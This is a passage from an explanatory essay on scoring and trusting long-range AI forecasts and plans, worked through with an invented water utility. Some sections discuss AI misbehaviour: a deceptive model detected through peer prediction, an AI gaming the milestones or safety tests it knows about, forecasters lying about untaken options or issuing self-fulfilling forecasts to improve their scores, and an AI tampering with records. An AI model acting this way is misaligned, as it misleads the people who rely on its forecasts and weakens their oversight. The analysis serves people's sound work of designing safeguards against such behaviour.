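On the main measure, the two prizes worked about equally well (p = 0.40). On the other measure, the accuracy prize did slightly better (p = 0.03), but that measure adds up the squared distances of all five quantiles from the outcome, so it favours narrow ranges whether or not they are calibrated. The result is encouraging for questions a few weeks ahead, because it shows that rewarding people for matching a good panel can motivate them as well as rewarding them for accuracy. It doesn't show whether the panel forecasts well ten years ahead.

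In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under various policies. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of 13 policies had a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median forecast without a new policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two outcomes from one pandemic don't show that the forecasters were bad, but they do show that separate teams can agree closely and be wrong in the same direction.

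In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nonetheless propose the method for very long-range questions. They think it would be worthwhile even if it improved only forecasts one to five years ahead.

### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Paying for agreement has an obvious defect: forecaster A, who gives every region the base rate, would do very well against other forecasters who do the same. *Peer prediction* fixes this by paying for answers that help someone predict other people's answers. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, an "expert" model estimates how likely another participant is to give a certain answer, then sees the first participant's answer and estimates again. The first participant earns

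$$\log \Pr(\text{other's answer} \mid \text{own answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{other's answer}).$$

If the expert's probability for the other participant's answer rises from 50% to 70%, the first participant earns log(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34. An answer the expert could have guessed anyway earns nothing, so A would get zero.

If participants and experts all start from the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues proved that an approximate version of this result holds when starting beliefs differ, provided the pool is large and its members are drawn independently from the same population. Neither theorem covers participants who collude.

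The researchers tested the method on four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of which they told to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The questions came from exams in subjects such as mathematics and law, and the method had no access to the correct answers. The scores detected deception best when the participants were much larger than the expert. The researchers also used the scores to retrain a model that they had previously trained to deceive, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than using the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. The results don't show that the method improves forecasts, because the honest copies already knew many of the exam answers, and nobody knows the answer to a question about events ten years away.

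Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version for probabilities. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the forecast closer to the final one. If $q$ is a person's forecast, $q'$ the one before it and $r$ the final one, the payment is

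$$r\log\frac{q}{q'} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q'}.$$

Someone who raises the forecast in the invented utility's market from 30% to 40% earns about 0.067 if the market closes at 50% and loses about 0.022 if it closes at 30%. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything.

The flat fees are meant to prevent exaggeration. A forecaster who comes just before the final one can gain by exaggerating, because the final forecaster will mistake the exaggeration for information and move towards it. If enough well-informed people forecast between the two, that influence fades and the final forecast becomes a reasonable stand-in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is then an equilibrium, assuming that everyone is rational, starts from the same beliefs, and has some information of their own that is independent of everyone else's given the outcome.

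The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls for experiments, which are badly needed. It expresses doubt that an ordinary prediction market would work if it paid out at its own final price, since traders would have no reason to care about the truth. In one case it describes, researchers settled a market this way because the scientific replications it covered were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real outcomes, so this result doesn't show whether a market would work if traders knew it would pay out at its final price.

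### Errors that every forecaster shares

None of these payments can correct a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose the true chance of a shortage in the invented utility's region is 30%, but every forecaster assumes that demand will stay flat and says 15%. One forecaster then notices that demand is growing. Giving the honest answer of 30% instead of 15% improves this forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.0225, but worsens their score by the same amount under reciprocal scoring with squared distances.

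So the shared error persists, and the one person who has found it loses money by saying so. Discussion can help if that person can convince the others. In a self-resolving market, later forecasters see the 30%, but they have to recognise it as information rather than a mistake. Under recursive forecasting, forecasters are penalised for a shared error only when the outcome arrives.

The problem is worst when the forecasters are copies of one model. A copy can predict the other copies' median by giving its own usual answer, so it gets a nearly perfect score for any answer that is stable from run to run, including the base rate. In a self-resolving market, copies with the same documents add almost no independent information, and the proof fails without it. Randomness between runs doesn't reliably help. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that all of a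 model's runs can give the same plausible wrong answer.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 settled Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes". Spiro concludes that they act as "a single oracle with noise". This slightly overstates their similarity, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unlikely event gives even excellent forecasters the same large error. If the Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.084 is used as a rough estimate of unavoidable error, removing it leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' avoidable errors, which is still high.

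Newer models also share errors on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which means they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, they would provide less than two independent judges would. The most accurate judges shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Agreement among the best available models may therefore be less informative than agreement among weaker ones.

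*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several independently trained models solve each problem once and chose the most common answer. This selected correct answers better than repeated runs of one model, by up to 20 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems. But models can get a mathematics problem wrong in many different ways, while forecasters who all missed the same trend will be wrong in the same direction. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that several models giving live trading advice shared a bias toward optimism.

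Some shared errors can also be detected without knowing the truth. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) extends consistency checks to groups of models. If two models both accept a pair of statements that can't both be true, they must share at least one error. This gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, since models can also share mistakes that don't contradict anything else they accept. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The improvement came from greater accuracy, and the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before.

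The invented utility should therefore choose a comparison group with different information, such as water engineers, farmers and models from several developers, rather than more copies of its own system. It should also mix in unmarked questions that will settle soon, so that a forecaster who only imitates the group risks a bad score. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide platform for forecasts up to 2050. The platform would label peer-based scores as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts. The utility should likewise not let any amount of agreement about 2036 make up for a poor record on past hosepipe bans.

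## Judging a plan rather than a prediction

The hypothetical utility's AI system gave a 30% chance of a shortage and recommended a reservoir. The recommendation implies that the region will do better with the reservoir than without it, which is a different kind of claim from the forecast. By 2036 the region will have spent ten years either with a reservoir or without one, so nobody will be able to observe both outcomes and compare them.

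Even the 30% is ambiguous when the utility has a decision to make, because the system has to allow for either choice. If the system assumes an even chance that the utility will build the reservoir, 30% could be the average of 50% without it and 10% with it. It could also be 30% either way, in which case the reservoir would be a waste of money. The managers need a separate forecast for each choice.

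### Conditional and causal forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of an outcome if some other event happens, such as the chance of a shortage if the region builds a reservoir. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the managers badly. Suppose 100 regions like the invented utility's have reached the end of a ten-year period. Forty were dry at the start and sixty were wet, and most of the dry ones built reservoirs.

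| Regions | Shortages among those that built | Shortages among those that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9 of 30 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Wet | 1 of 10 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| All | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

The reservoirs in these records cut the risk of a shortage by 20 percentage points in dry regions and made no difference in wet ones. But a forecaster who answered the literal question from the same records would put the risk at 25% if a region builds and 17% if it doesn't. Both figures are accurate, but they make reservoirs look harmful because regions already short of water built most of them.

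A *causal forecast* gives the chance of the outcome if someone makes a choice, whatever usually leads people to make it. Statisticians write the choice as *do(build)*. If dryness is the only thing that affects both building and shortages, we can calculate the causal forecast by weighting each kind of region by how common it is:

$$P(\text{shortage}\mid do(\text{build}))=\sum_x P(\text{shortage}\mid \text{build},x)\,P(x)$$

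Here $x$ is "dry" or "wet". If every region built a reservoir, 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% would have a shortage. If none did, 26% would. A utility that knows its own region is dry should use the 20-point difference for dry regions instead of the 8-point average. But if the dry regions that built reservoirs were also better run, some of that 20-point difference came from better management rather than the reservoirs.

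Confounding can also hide an effect completely. If reservoirs had cut the risk in dry regions from 50% to 19%, about 17% of both groups would have had shortages, and the reservoirs would have looked useless. That makes it unsafe to follow the advice in FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, that a condition doesn't bear on the outcome if the forecasts with and without it are nearly identical. The guide does recommend a different tool when the customer controls the condition.

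In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion would be if the US legislated a pause on training the most advanced AI, and how likely without one. It answered 62% with a pause and 8% without. Opus 5 gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that Congress would act so suddenly only after some great shock, which would probably cause the damage too. It didn't think the pause itself would cause disasters.

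The same caution applies to AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of AI forecasts of catastrophe. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. We can't conclude that holding capabilities down would lower the risk in proportion, because rapid progress may come with more investment and competition.

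FutureSearch addresses this by telling its forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker in person, just before the choice, and to make a separate forecast for each option, including how other people would react. It expects this to work when one identifiable person or body supplies the context and will soon make a decision that can't easily be reversed. A decision to build a reservoir is hard to reverse, but regulators and planning authorities will share in making it. The evidence for the method is the company's own impression that the system reasons about as well as a great human adviser, and its published track record is for ordinary forecasts.

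### What tests of AI systems have found

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional forecasts about a year before November 2026. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea. The experts Alexander interviewed expect gradual improvement. They think current models are still worse than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the models compare with an average smart person. The institute is working on a new benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

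Alexander also describes a way to build causal forecasts from conditional ones. The forecaster lists everything that might affect both the choice and the outcome, then makes a forecast for each combination. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method would solve the invented utility's problem only if the list included "dry".

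The most direct recent evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance so that the difference between the groups measures its effect. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, used language models to simulate the participants in two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. In the part of the Swedish trial they held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models they had trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

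Training the models on a fifth of the trial's participants corrected the predicted vaccination rates but not the predicted effects. The payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 percentage points in that fifth, and the models estimated its effect at 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across the five Swedish treatments, the models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast that no treatment would have any effect. The trials were too small to show whether the models had learned anything about the effects.

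The same models were fairly good at predicting which Swedes would get vaccinated, with 15% to 17% less squared error than predictions based on each group's average rate. Batistoni and colleagues explain that a five-point treatment effect changes the Brier score by only about 0.002, so a forecaster can have an excellent score without being able to predict what the treatment does. For the invented utility, a strong forecasting record is therefore very weak evidence for the recommended reservoir.

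These results may not hold for current systems, because they come from GPT-4o and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o estimated the payment's effect at 4.2 points without special training, but it may have reproduced the figure from its training data. The figure matches the estimate for the whole trial, which was published before the model was trained.

### Replaying a game with one change

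Researchers can run a computer game both with and without a given change. Lee and colleagues copied saved games of Freeciv, the strategy game in their forecasting benchmark, changed one thing and let the computer play on. In one test they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. They then checked whether a model told about the change predicted the altered game more accurately than its original forecast did.

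All nine models the researchers examined did better on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. To check that models weren't just reacting to the word "if", they also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score barely changed (0.165 against 0.169). With the real change to a republic, it scored 0.360, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. So the model responded to the change itself, but the result is no evidence that it knew what the change would do.

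Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations. A proper test would need 1,000 replays each of the original and the altered game, the number per game in their November version. If a war broke out in 30% of the original replays and 20% of the altered ones, the change would have made war about ten percentage points less likely, with a standard error of about two points. Researchers could then score the forecaster's causal estimate separately. Alexander reports that the institute plans to use Freeciv this way to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts.

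### Checking a plan against similar projects

The managers can check the plan's budget and timetable without a causal model by using *reference-class forecasting*, which the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed for large projects. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains, the planner collects completed projects of the same kind, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and raises the new estimate until the risk of exceeding it is acceptable. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

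The reference class for a reservoir is large dams, which usually go over budget. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) compared estimated and actual costs, adjusted for inflation, for 245 of them. Three quarters cost more than estimated. The median overrun was 27%, but the average was 96% because costs more than doubled for two dams in ten and more than tripled for one in ten. Estimates didn't improve between 1934 and 2007.

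Suppose the invented utility's AI system prices the reservoir at £200 million.

| Basis for the budget | Increase | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's estimate | none | £200 million |
| Median dam | 27% | £254 million |
| Average dam | 96% | £392 million |
| 20% risk of going over | about 100% | about £400 million |
| 10% risk of going over | about 200% | about £600 million |

Which row to use depends on the question. To decide how much money to have available, the managers should choose a risk they can accept. To decide whether the reservoir is worth building, they should use the average, because it includes the rare disasters. The typical dam in the study had forecast benefits of 1.4 times its cost. If the AI system forecasts £280 million of benefits on that basis, they come to only 0.71 times the average cost, and the reservoir loses money.

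The timetable matters just as much. On average, dams took 44% longer to build than planned. If the AI system plans to finish in six years, the managers should expect about 8.6 years. Suppose the 30% is the ten-year risk of a shortage without a reservoir, the yearly risk is steady, and the reservoir would end all shortages once it opened. Finishing on time would then cut the ten-year risk to 19%, but finishing after 8.6 years would cut it only to 26%.

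Large projects of other kinds also overrun. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) examined 2,062 public projects in 104 countries and found average cost overruns ranging from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. In *The statistical blind spot in infrastructure risk analysis*, Landman describes a newer version of Flyvbjerg's database with more than 16,000 projects. Nine in ten of its megaprojects ran over budget, finished late or both.

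The figures on benefits are less reliable than those on costs. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) reports that among 327 projects with data on both, costs averaged 1.53 times the estimate and benefits 0.89 times. But researchers in this field usually count only first-year benefits, because later data are rare. A reservoir may still be filling in its first year, and its main benefit may not come until a drought decades later.

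Some of the overrun may come from selection rather than bias. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that if people build only the projects that look good on paper, those projects tend to disappoint even when every estimate is honest. This matters a great deal for AI planners because they can produce a hundred plans in an afternoon. Suppose none of the plans has any net value, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of £50 million. The highest estimate will be about £77 million among ten plans and about £125 million among a hundred. The managers should therefore ask how many plans the system considered, and get a fresh estimate for the winner from someone who doesn't know why the managers want it.

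They should also choose the reference class themselves. The 40 North American dams overran by an average of 11%, compared with 104% elsewhere, so a planner who wanted the reservoir to look cheap could quote £222 million by using only those dams. The regional difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for dam size and other factors.

### Early indicators of a long-run effect

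Once a plan is under way, the managers will want to know before 2036 whether it is working. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a method for this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). The method uses old records to convert early results into a prediction of the long-run outcome, then compares that prediction between people who received a programme and people who didn't.

This method is hard to apply to a single reservoir but suits a programme that the utility can introduce in some places and not others. Suppose the hypothetical utility repairs pipes and installs meters in a random half of its 200 supply zones, then measures summer demand two years later. In past records, 15% of zones with low demand had restrictions within ten years, compared with 35% of zones with high demand. At the two-year measurement, demand is low in 70% of the treated zones and 40% of the others.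 The index therefore predicts restrictions in 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 35% = 21% of the treated zones and 27% of the others, an estimated ten-year reduction of six percentage points.

In symbols, let $W$ show whether a zone received the programme, $S$ be the early results and $Y$ the long-run outcome. If $h(S)$ is the average outcome that past records show for those early results, the estimated effect is

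$$\mathbb{E}[h(S)\mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[h(S)\mid W=0].$$

This equals the true effect only if the programme affects $Y$ entirely through $S$. Two zones with the same demand after two years must have the same chance of restrictions whether or not they received the programme. The link between demand and restrictions must also be the same now as in the old records.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of data from a randomised job-training programme in California. The index used only employment rates from the first year and a half, but it accurately estimated the effect on average employment over all nine years. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate using all nine years of data, an improvement that would otherwise take about 2.4 times as many participants. The index can be more precise because it leaves out later ups and downs in employment that have nothing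 to do with the programme.

This was a favourable case, since the early results and the long-run outcome were both employment. The utility's index could go wrong more easily. If developers used the saved water to connect new houses, the treated zones could end up with restrictions four points more often than their early demand implied, and the true effect would be two points instead of six. The old records may also come from wetter decades, when high demand was less dangerous. A partial check is to add another early measure, such as groundwater levels, and see whether the estimate changes a lot, which would mean the first version missed something.

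### Milestones that a planner can influence

These early indicators are much less reliable when an AI planner knows about them or chooses them. Suppose the planner offers households a water-saving rebate that ends just after the two-year reading. Demand falls in the treated zones, and the index predicts that the ten-year risk of restrictions will fall by six points. Demand then recovers, and the risk is the same as before. The old records linked low demand to fewer restrictions in zones where nobody was trying to produce a low reading on a certain date.

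Arun gives an example from AI safety. Researchers ask a model which method of detecting dangerous AI systems will work best, and they test the answer on AI systems they have deliberately made dangerous. The model therefore has an incentive to recommend a method that works on those systems, even if it would miss a real case.

Even an honest planner that compares fifty plans and picks the one with the best predicted two-year demand will tend to favour plans that affect demand at two years and nothing else. Better forecasts of two-year demand would make the problem worse.

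The managers can choose the milestones before the planner proposes anything, and keep some secret. They can also favour measures that are hard to fake, such as the volume of water stored at the end of a dry summer. These precautions help, but the planner may guess a secret measure, and managers who ask the same model to suggest milestones have not chosen them independently. The strongest check is to follow a random sample of zones for the full ten years, though its results come too late for the first decision.

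### Forecasts that change what they predict

A good warning can look like a bad forecast if people act on it. Suppose an AI system gives each of 100 regions a 60% chance of a shortage, and all of them lay emergency pipelines that cut the risk to 15%. About 15 regions run short, so the forecast looks four times too high. If the system had forecast 15%, no region would have laid a pipeline and about 60 would have run short. If regions lay pipelines only when the forecast is above 50%, no forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 50% lowers the risk to 15% and any other forecast leaves it at 60%.

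*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast correct if it matches the distribution of outcomes that follows once it is made. A forecast is *self-defeating* if making it causes it to be incorrect, and *self-fulfilling* if making it causes it to be correct. Forecasters can avoid self-defeating forecasts by giving a separate forecast for each possible response. For example, "60% without a pipeline and 15% with one" is correct whatever the regions do.

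This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response the forecaster names. If farmers also read the forecast and drill their own wells, the risk without a pipeline will depend on what the forecaster published. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if all we know is which things influence which, we can only be sure that a correct forecast exists when the named responses block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

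An ordinary scoring rule can reward a forecaster for lying. Suppose a dry region has a 95% chance of a shortage if it does nothing and a 50% chance if it builds, and its managers choose whichever option has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster persuades them to build and can expect a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A dishonest forecaster says the risk is 99% if they build, so they do nothing. The forecaster is then scored only on the accurate 95% forecast and can expect a score of about 0.05. The region is left with the higher risk of a shortage, and the false forecast is never tested because the managers didn't build.

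One fix Boeken and colleagues propose is to give the forecaster a stake in the result. If the region deducts half the Brier score, plus one point if there is a shortage, the honest forecaster expects to lose 0.625 points and the dishonest one 0.974. But an AI system with a stake in avoiding recorded shortages also has a reason to tamper with the records.

Their other fix is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true chance, so that forecasters aren't penalized when an outcome is unpredictable. For a yes-or-no question, estimating the squared gap without bias takes at least two independent outcomes, and the utility's region will provide only one, because the decade happens once. This score also removes the reward for the lie but doesn't penalize it, because the false forecast is still about an option that nobody took.

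An older method penalizes inaccurate forecasts, including those about the option that looks worse, by making some choices at random. For example, managers could take the worse-looking option one time in twenty and count its score twenty times to make up for how rarely that forecast is tested. This is reasonable for pipe repairs across 200 zones, but no utility would choose a £400 million reservoir at random.

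Self-fulfilling forecasts are more troubling, because they score well. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a forecaster whether their competitors will stay cautious over the next six months. The forecaster predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides slowing down alone is too risky, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true.

Suppose that publishing a 20% forecast of a race would keep the companies calm enough to make the chance of a race 20%, while publishing a 90% forecast would alarm them enough to make it 90%. Either forecast would be correct, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.16 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A forecaster who cared only about its score would therefore publish the 90% forecast, even though doing so would make a race more likely.

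Arun mentions two possible remedies. We could ask what would happen if nobody received the forecast, or train a model to ignore its own influence on other people. Both have problems, and because people do receive the forecast in the real world, we can't score the answer against what happens. Boeken and colleagues note that some COVID-19 forecasters looked only a short way ahead, before new policies could have much effect, but nobody can do that with a ten-year forecast. The invented utility can at least record who saw each forecast and what they did about it, so that nobody later mistakes a successful warning for a false alarm.

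### Telling a bad plan from bad luck

If the invented utility builds the reservoir and the region still runs short, the managers can learn more from how the plan failed than from the failure alone. Suppose an extreme drought comes in one decade in ten. A good plan would fail in 90% of the extreme-drought decades and 2% of the others, while a bad plan would fail in all of the extreme-drought decades and 20% of the others. Overall, the good plan would fail in about 11% of decades and the bad plan in 28%.

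A manager who was undecided about the plan and then learned only that there had been a shortage should put the chance that the plan was bad at 72%. That chance falls to 53% if the manager also learns that the shortage came in an extreme drought, because almost any plan would have failed, and rises to 91% if it came in an ordinary decade.

The managers can make this judgement only if they wrote down beforehand which conditions the plan should withstand. They should also record the expected cost, opening date and demand, because each estimate can be wrong on its own. If a reservoir opens three years late but heavy rain prevents a shortage, the planning still failed, and a review of only the plans that ended badly would miss that failure.

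If similar regions without new reservoirs had far more shortages in the same drought, that also suggests the reservoir probably worked, even though it didn't prevent this shortage. The regions must have been equally dry at the start, or the comparison will repeat the mistake in the table of 100 regions.

The utility can also replay the decision. Using everything it knew on the day it decided, it can run its water model through 1,000 possible weather sequences and count the failures with and without the reservoir. If the plan fails in 110 runs and doing nothing fails in 300, the decision was probably sound and the region was unlucky. The model may share the plan's mistakes, though. If both assumed flat demand, a shortage caused by growing demand will look like bad luck, so the managers should first compare the model's assumptions with what happened.

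## Decisions and oversight under a diffuse forecast

Suppose the invented utility's AI system is well calibrated but, ten years ahead, can barely tell risky regions from safe ones. Its 30% forecast is then reliable as a probability, but little more informative than the base rate of 20%. The managers still have to decide about the reservoir, and whether the ten percentage points matter depends on what protection costs and how much damage a shortage would do.

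### When a forecast should change a decision

Meteorologists have studied this kind of choice since the 1920s with the *cost-loss model*, which Richardson (2003), in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out for weather forecasts. A user can pay a cost $C$ for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss $L$. If the event has probability $p$, going without protection costs $pL$ on average, so protection is worth buying when

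$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

This example uses a loss of 100 and the 100 invented regions from earlier. Forecaster A always said 20%. Forecaster B said 10% or 30% and was calibrated. Forecaster C said 5% where the true figure was 15%, and 80% where it was 40%.

If protection costs 20, users should buy it wherever the risk is above 20%. A's users face an average cost of 20 per region whether they protect every region or none. B's users spend 1,000 protecting the 50 riskier regions and lose 500 to the five shortages elsewhere, an average of 15 per region. C's users spend 400 protecting 20 regions and lose 1,200 to the 12 shortages that C rated unlikely, an average of 16. With perfect foresight, users would protect only the 20 regions that ran short, at an average cost of 4.

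Richardson measures the *relative value* of a forecast as the share of the possible saving that it delivers:

$$V=\frac{\text{cost using the base rate}-\text{cost using the forecast}}{\text{cost using the base rate}-\text{cost with perfect foresight}}$$

| Cost of protection | A (base rate) | B | C | Perfect foresight | B's relative value | C's relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 2 | 0% | −50% |
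| 20 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 4 | 31% | 25% |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 6 | 0% | 14% |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 10 | 0% | −20% |

The Brier score ranks B first, A second and C last, but no single ranking suits every user. B is worth nothing to someone whose protection costs 50, because none of its forecasts is high enough to justify the expense. C does harm at that cost, because its "80%" regions have an actual risk of 40% and aren't worth protecting. At a cost of 30, however, C is the most useful. One of its two groups is above the threshold for protection and the other is below it, by both forecast and actual risk, so the exaggeration doesn't change what the user does.

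A calibrated forecaster like B can be useless, but it can't do harm on average. In each group of regions with the same forecast, the user pays on average the smaller of $C$ and $fL$, where $f$ is the true frequency in that group. Averaged over all regions, this is never more than the smaller of $C$ and the average loss, which is what someone with only the base rate would pay. This is the practical reason to prefer a diffuse, calibrated forecast to an impressive one with unknown calibration.

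For the invented utility, the choice between 20% and 30% matters only if protection costs between 20% and 30% of the loss. The managers should protect if it costs 10% of the loss and not if it costs 60%, whichever figure is right. If it costs 25%, protecting would save 5% of the loss on average if the AI system's 30% is right, but waste 5% on average if the base rate of 20% is right. The managers can work out which case applies before spending any time on the forecast.

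Real thresholds are often low. Richardson cites cost-loss ratios of 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. If the invented utility's ratio were 3%, the base rate alone would justify protecting every region. A forecast could help only by identifying regions with a risk below 3%, so B, whose lowest forecast is 10%, could not help. Users with such low thresholds need a forecaster whose very low probabilities are trustworthy, and C's worst error is in its very low probabilities.

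### What a skill score hides

B's Brier score is only 6% better than the base rate's, yet B delivers 31% of the possible saving to a user whose protection costs 20. Richardson shows that Brier skill equals the overall value for a hypothetical group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and most of that group gets nothing from B. A forecast's relative value is greatest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, because if they had only the base rate, protecting and not protecting would have the same expected cost.

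The gap can be much larger for rare events. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts had a Brier skill of 6%, but their relative value reached about 60% for the users they suited best. A forecast that looks diffuse on a leaderboard can therefore be very valuable to some users. To find out whether it is one of them, the utility should score forecasters by what its own decisions would have cost if it had used their forecasts.

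A decision-maker who needs a general score for forecasts can choose one that emphasises the probability thresholds at which they would act. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, whereas the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, a threshold of 3% gets almost nine times the weight of a threshold of 50%.

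*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) applied relative value to forecasts from FluSight, a US influenza forecasting challenge. The user had to decide at the start of each season whether to prepare for a severe one. Five of the six forecasting models had positive value at some cost-loss ratio. Averaged over nearly all ratios, though, five of the six were worse than relying on past frequencies, and the models' values had no clear relationship to their original ranking. These averages show that a model can score respectably and still give costly advice, but only one of the seven seasons was severe, so they can't show which model to use.

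The same can happen with AI forecasters. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested language models on 1,367 prediction-market events, three quarters of them in sport. Betting on the forecasts of any of the five models they highlighted would have lost money. Grok-4 ranked second of the five on Brier score but fourth on betting return, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked third on Brier score and second on return. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the change of order could be due to chance.

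The basic model also has to allow for partial protection. If a pipeline costs 20 but prevents only half of a loss of 100, the threshold is 20/50, or 40%, and B's 30% no longer justifies building it. The managers should also lower the threshold if they can't afford a large loss. Someone who would rather pay 20 for certain than run a 15% risk of losing 100 is risk-averse, and Richardson's model accounts for this by measuring how bad each outcome would be instead of how much money it would lose. Risk aversion matters more for a reservoir than for gritting roads, because the utility makes the decision once in a generation and can't rely on luck averaging out.

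Losses can also build on each other, and users may stop trusting forecasts after repeated false alarms. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for both effects. A second dry year may cost the invented utility far more than the first, and the public may ignore a fourth hosepipe ban after three unnecessary ones.

### Paying to keep a choice open

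The managers don't have to choose between building now and never building. They could wait five years and decide with a better forecast. Suppose protection costs 20, a shortage costs 100 and the risk is 20%, so that protecting now and never protecting both cost 20. A calibrated forecast in five years will give either 5% (in 80% of cases) or 80% (in the other 20%). After a forecast of 5% the managers would do nothing and lose 5 on average. After a forecast of 80% they would pay 20 for protection. Waiting therefore costs

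$$0.8\times 5+0.2\times 20=8.$$

This is 12 less than deciding now, so the managers should be willing to pay up to 12 to keep the choice open. To justify that payment, they need good reason to expect a sharper forecast later, but today's forecast doesn't have to be sharp.

| Forecast in five years | Average cost of waiting | Most that keeping the choice open is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every case | 20 | 0 |
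| 10% or 30%, equally often | 15 | 5 |
| 5% (four times in five) or 80%, calibrated | 8 | 12 |
| 5% or 80%, but the true risks are 15% and 40% | 16 | 4 |

The last row shows forecaster C again. Managers who expect a sharp forecast but get an overconfident one will have given up too much by waiting for it.

Suppose that buying the land and finishing the design would cost 5, and that the forecast in five years will be the calibrated one in the third row. The AI system's current 30% implies a one-in-three chance that the later forecast will be 80%. Keeping the choice open then costs 5 + ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 20 = 15, compared with 20 for building now and 30 for doing nothing. By the same calculation, the utility should do nothing if today's risk is below about 11%, build at once if it is above 55%, and keep the choice open in between.

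Both the base rate of 20% and the AI system's 30% lie well inside that range, so the managers can act sensibly without settling which is right. The calculation also shows why an irreversible step calls for stronger evidence. If the managers had to make a final decision today, they should build at any risk above 20%, but if they can wait, they should build immediately only if the risk is above 55%.

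These figures assume that no shortage occurs before year five, that money later is worth the same as money now, and that the utility still has time to build. The first assumption is the most dangerous. If there were an extra 5% risk of a shortage before the review, which protecting now would prevent, waiting would cost 5 more and its advantage would shrink from 12 to 7, and an extra risk of 12% would eliminate the advantage.

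Discounting usually favours waiting, because 20 paid in five years is worth only about 17 today at 3% a year. Rising construction prices make waiting less attractive. If protection cost 30 by then, keeping the choice open would be worth 10 instead of 12.

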